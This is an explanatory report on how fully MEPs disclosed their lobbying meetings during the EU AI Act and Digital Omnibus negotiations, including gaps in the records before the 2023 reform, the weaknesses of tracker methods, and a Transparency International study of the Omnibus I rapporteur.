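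The deal of December 2023 removed most of the binding duties the Parliament had sought for general-purpose AI, including checks on fundamental rights. It kept transparency rules and placed heavier obligations on models trained with computing power above a set threshold, which only GPT-4 met at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner organisations overstated the change when they wrote, on the eve of the Parliament's final vote, that general-purpose AI was "largely exempted" from the rules. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes duties of transparency towards regulators and the businesses that build on the models, as well as duties on intellectual property.

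The negotiators also thought they had secured more than transparency. In spring 2025 the Commission was preparing a code of practice for these models and, according to Fortune (2025), faced lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. A draft made it voluntary for developers of the most powerful models to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eunews (2025) reported that Benifei and other negotiators protested in a letter that this "was never the intention" of the agreement. The signatories included shadow rapporteurs from the EPP and the liberals, the two groups that had declared most of the industry meetings.

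## How complete are the records, and what changed when every MEP had to report?

The meeting records from the AI Act years have large gaps. Until November 2023 most MEPs could choose whether to publish their meetings, and roughly four in ten published none between mid-2019 and mid-2022. The Parliament then required all MEPs and their assistants to report meetings, and the number declared rose sharply. Disclosure was still uneven in early 2026, when MEPs negotiated the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act. One rapporteur's list of meetings was detailed, but a shadow rapporteur's had been blank for months.

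### Who published before the reform

Teixeira and colleagues counted 28,344 published meetings that took place between July 2019 and June 2022. The number was highest in the first year, then dropped, perhaps partly because of the pandemic, and didn't recover.

Every MEP from Luxembourg and 95% of those from Sweden published at least one meeting in the three years, compared with 10% of those from Greece. The AI Act's co-rapporteurs came from countries with low rates, Benifei from Italy (42%) and Tudorache from Romania (36%). Weighting each country's rate by its number of seats gives about 59% for the whole Parliament. That figure overstates how regularly MEPs reported, because one meeting in three years was enough to count. In the third year, the Greens and Renew were the only groups where more than half the members published a meeting.

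The national rates reveal little about Benifei and Tudorache, who had to publish their AI Act meetings, but they matter more for ordinary members. If a lobbyist met a Romanian backbencher about the Act in 2022, there was a good chance that the meeting was never published. Teixeira and colleagues add that many MEPs who were required to publish their meetings were not complying.

The political groups were even further apart than the countries:

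| Political group | Average meetings published per MEP, July 2019 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 111.8 |
| Renew | 60.8 |
| S&D | 50.0 |
| The Left | 33.2 |
| EPP | 27.2 |
| ECR | 6.6 |
| MEPs outside any group | 3.3 |
| ID | 2.5 |

(Teixeira and colleagues call the ID figure a yearly one in their text, but the averages fit the total of 28,344 only if they cover all three years.)

Greens may really have held more meetings than EPP members, but probably not four times as many. EPP members also published more meetings each year, while most groups published fewer, with the largest falls among the Greens and the S&D. None of the AI Act's fourteen negotiators is among the 15 MEPs with the most published meetings, all of whom had at least 271. This doesn't show that the negotiators left out more meetings than those 15 did because, as Teixeira and colleagues point out, an MEP far down the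 list may have published every meeting while one near the top left out many.

Country, group and role overlap, so a table for only one of them can't show which matters most. A German Green who chairs a committee might publish meetings because of any of the three. Font Borrás and Pérez-Durán's (2024) data for their article *Legislative transparency in the European Parliament* combine MEPs' meetings with details of each MEP, party and country. Researchers need that combination to separate differences between countries from differences between groups.

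### What the gaps do to a count

If some MEPs publish a larger share of their meetings than others, the apparent mix of lobbyists changes even if nobody hides a particular kind of meeting. Suppose a Green and a conservative each hold 100 meetings on a law. The Green has 50 with business and 50 with civil society, and the conservative has 80 with business and 20 with civil society. Business therefore has 130 of the 200 meetings, or 65%. If the Green publishes 90 meetings and the conservative 30, each in the same proportions as the meetings they held, readers will see 69 business meetings out of 120, or 57.5%.

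Something similar probably happened with AI. Business had 56% of the AI meetings that MEPs had declared by January 2023, and the EPP, which met industry far more than civil society, published far fewer meetings per member than the Greens. On that basis, the true business share was higher than 56%. How much higher is unclear, partly because Renew also leaned towards industry but published many meetings.

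MEPs could also choose which of their own meetings to report. Leaving out an awkward lunch with a technology company would lower the business share further, while not bothering to log a quick catch-up with a familiar campaigner would raise it. The first kind of omission seems more likely to be deliberate, but the data can't show how often either happened.

Missing records also make rankings of lobbyists less reliable. The consumer group BEUC came second on AI with 18 meetings, perhaps partly because it met MEPs who published their meetings. A company that lobbied mainly the ECR and ID groups would hardly have appeared. The gaps also affect the 2023 study that used language models to compare MEPs' views with those of lobbyists, because some pairs of MEPs and lobbyists with no declared meeting must have met. This would tend to make the link between agreement and meetings look weaker than it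 was.

### The assistants' meetings

Before the reform, MEPs' assistants could meet any lobbyist without anyone recording it. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet staff, because "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting".

This is one anonymous person's view, and assistants have some reason to stress their own importance, but it makes sense. A rapporteur on a law with thousands of amendments can't handle each one personally, so a lobbyist who wants to change one line of an amendment needs the person working on the text. The MEP's own list might then show an introductory meeting in spring and nothing from the weeks when her assistant and the lobbyist discussed wording.

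Leaving out meetings with assistants probably hid some lobbyists more than others. Companies with permanent staff in Brussels can keep in touch with dozens of assistants. A small charity that visits twice a year is more likely to ask for half an hour with the MEP, and a rapporteur would have had to publish that meeting.

### The 2023 reform

The reform followed Qatargate, a corruption scandal that broke in December 2022, when Belgian police arrested one of the Parliament's vice-presidents and several others in an investigation into suspected payments from Qatar and Morocco in return for influence. The Parliament changed its rules in September 2023, according to Soler and Dell'Anna's *Defence sector intensifies lobbying efforts in the EU Parliament, new data shows*. The wider duty applied from November, according to *Methodology & caveats*, a page on the independent tracking site MP of the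 Week.

Since then, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists and with representatives of non-EU countries' public authorities. Negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, so the new rule covered only about the last month of the trilogues. For the fourteen MEPs who led on the Act, the rule mainly added their assistants' meetings and their own meetings with foreign officials. If Tudorache had gone to Washington in November instead of September, he would have had to list his appointments at the White House and the State Department.

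Later records include contacts with foreign bodies. Voss logged a meeting on AI with Britain's AI Safety Institute in December 2024. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, met Canada's mission to the EU and Mila, a Quebec research institute, in May 2025 to discuss the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside AI, Porche found that MEPs in the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group or in no group had repeatedly met official representatives of China, Russia or Belarus.

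The reform still left out unscheduled conversations. It also didn't cover the political groups' policy advisers, who were among those Schyns's source credited with the drafting. Porche wants the duty to cover all Parliament staff. MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists. The Commission is stricter. According to Kergueno, since December 2024 more than 1,400 of its officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish both their meetings and the minutes.

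Enforcement is weak. Porche calls the available penalties, such as reprimands, unfit for purpose, and Kergueno told Soler and Dell'Anna that MEPs who fail to publish usually face no consequences. No oversight body actively polices the declarations. MEPs can also edit or remove entries after publishing them.

### More lobbying or more reporting?

MEPs published over 30,000 meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in June 2024, which Porche puts at 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term. According to Kergueno, the total had reached 63,518 by 27 April 2026, almost as many as the 64,151 for the whole of the previous five-year term. MP of the Week's data included 65,238 meetings by 8 June, so the total has probably now passed that of the previous term.

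Most of the rise must come from the new rule, since MEPs didn't quadruple their meetings and the figures now include assistants' meetings, which weren't counted before. But some of it may be a real increase in meetings. Soler and Dell'Anna report 197 meetings on defence in about a year, compared with 78 in the previous five years, and European governments were spending far more on defence by then. It will be just as hard to tell whether a difference between AI meetings in 2022 and 2025 reflects more lobbying or more complete reporting.

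The clearest improvement is that fewer MEPs publish nothing. In the first three years of the previous term, about 41% of MEPs published no meetings. Only one year into this term, Porche found 88 such MEPs, or about 12%. Every Green had published by then, but nearly 40% of the members of Europe of Sovereign Nations and those without a group had not. Patriots for Europe, another far-right group and the third largest in the Parliament, accounted for only 4% of the meetings.

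So a count made today is still skewed by political group, though much less than in 2022. Many of the new entries are also too vague to be of much use.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI was a fair test of the new rule because it was an amendment to the same law and some of the same MEPs worked on it. The two lead committees were again Internal Market and Civil Liberties. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) names Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, as rapporteur for Internal Market and McNamara as rapporteur for Civil Liberties. Benifei and Voss returned as shadow rapporteurs.

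The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May and the Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to a summary by the Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The AI Act itself had taken more than two years to reach a deal.

McNamara's list is the kind of record the reform's supporters wanted. *Michael McNamara* (2026), a page on MP of the Week, shows 19 meetings he held as rapporteur between 3 February and 16 April. He linked them to the amendment's procedure number, 2025/0359(COD). Twelve took place before the committees' report of 19 March, five in the following week and two during the negotiations with the Council.

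At least 11 of the 19 meetings were with companies or trade associations, including OpenAI, IBM, Adobe, Mastercard, the European Banking Federation and DOT Europe. He also met the Irish media regulator, a doctors' organisation and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a human rights group. One further entry has the subject "AI Omnibus" but no procedure number. The organisation listed is Fair Seas, which is also the name of an Irish campaign for marine protection, so the subject may be a mistake.

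This list covers the meetings of only one rapporteur, McNamara. The European Parliament's *Arba Kokalari* confirms that Kokalari shared responsibility for the report, and she had the same duty to publish her meetings. She belongs to a different group and worked for a different committee, so McNamara's list can't substitute for hers.

#### Benifei and Voss

MP of the Week tries to check whether shadow rapporteurs have declared meetings on the laws they follow. MEPs can add a law's procedure number to a meeting entry, and the site searches for that number. If it finds at least one match for a shadow rapporteur, it marks the law with a tick.

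Benifei gets a tick for the Digital Omnibus on AI because MP of the Week matched two of his meetings to it, one with Siemens on 9 December 2025 and one with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, on 13 January 2026. Both took place before he became shadow rapporteur on 28 January. They are relevant to the law, and he declared them properly as an ordinary member, but they don't show whom he met while negotiating it.

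Two later meetings might count. On 3 February, Benifei met associations of magazine and newspaper publishers about the "Digital Omnibus", and on 10 February he met the European Trade Union Confederation about the "AI Act". He gave no procedure number for either, so the site's check missed them. A human reader would probably count the meeting with the unions. The meeting with the publishers is less certain, because the Commission had proposed two digital omnibuses, and the one on data and privacy rules also concerned publishers.

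The method can therefore credit a shadow rapporteur for meetings held before he had the job and miss those he held afterwards. McNamara's page gives him a compliance score of only 16.7%, despite his 19 clearly labelled meetings as rapporteur, because he was shadow rapporteur on six other files and only one of them has a match. *Methodology & caveats* describes these scores as lower-confidence figures and says that a low one may just mean that no meetings took place.

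Missing procedure numbers can't explain Voss's case. *Axel Voss* (2026) has no match for the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it also shows no declared meetings on any subject after 24 November 2025. He became shadow rapporteur on 2 February 2026. In the previous 16 months he had declared 149 meetings, about nine a month, and had usually labelled those on his own reports carefully.

The complete halt seems more likely to mean that Voss stopped publishing his meetings than that he stopped holding them, though he may have been absent or had some other reason. The data date from 8 June, eight days before the Parliament's final vote, and he may have added entries afterwards. The Parliament's own pages show any late additions by him or Benifei. But judging by the June data, a reader following the negotiations could not have learned of any lobbyist whom the EPP's shadow rapporteur met about the law.

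One of Voss's earlier entries, dated 1 September 2025, covers copyright and generative AI and links to 121 organisations in the Transparency Register. The tracker counts the entry as one meeting and its long string of names as one organisation, so its total for all his meetings is only 120 different organisations.

### The study of Jörgen Warborn

In October 2026 Transparency International EU used a fuller record of meetings to examine the lobbying around Omnibus I, a package that cut back two laws on companies' environmental and human rights duties. Its report, *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), covers the meetings of Jörgen Warborn, the Swedish EPP member who was the Parliament's rapporteur, and of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible. Warborn's meetings run from 16 July 2024 to 1 October 2026 and include those of his assistants.

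Kotecký (2026) reported in *Pod vlivem korporací*, for the Czech news site Deník Referendum, that companies accounted for 73% of Warborn's meetings and 82% of Dombrovskis's. In 2025 Warborn met organisations with links to US interests more often than those from any other country, including Sweden. Small and medium-sized firms and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of the combined meetings of Warborn, Dombrovskis and Dombrovskis's cabinet, although both politicians had presented the package as relief for small firms.

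McNamara's figure of 58% (11 out of 19) covers one law over ten weeks, while Warborn's 73% covers everything he worked on for more than two years, so the two are not directly comparable. Many of the meetings behind Warborn's percentage may have had nothing to do with the law in question, which is also a weakness of the counts of "AI meetings" in 2023. The figure for small firms also depends on how general business federations are classified, since they often have small firms among their members.

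The study describes a closed roundtable that the Commission held with 110 organisations in February 2025 instead of a public consultation. At least two-thirds represented business and 13 described themselves as NGOs. The Commission did not include the roundtable in its published meetings, because its rules exempt meetings it calls to gather information. Transparency International EU got the list of participants 17 months later, through a request for documents. ExxonMobil, which had met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later said that one of the two laws had been "modified because of our advocacy".

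*Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026) reports that the Commission disputes the study's accusations. The Commission had said it used a fast procedure because the situation was urgent and European companies had to stay competitive. Warborn had defended the package as "less bureaucracy and a smaller burden", especially for small and medium-sized firms, in a statement that Kotecký quotes in Czech.

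Transparency International EU was not a neutral observer of Warborn, because in December 2025 it had joined nine other organisations in a complaint to the Parliament about his outside interests (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025, *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP*). Warborn was president of SME Europe, the EPP-linked association that had met Voss about the AI Act in 2022. Bloom, a French environmental group that filed its own complaint, accused him of concealing the post when he became rapporteur. But according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus I* (2025), he had listed it in his declaration of private interests. That declaration is separate from the meeting log, so a reader who looked only at Warborn's meetings could easily have missed his link to SME Europe.
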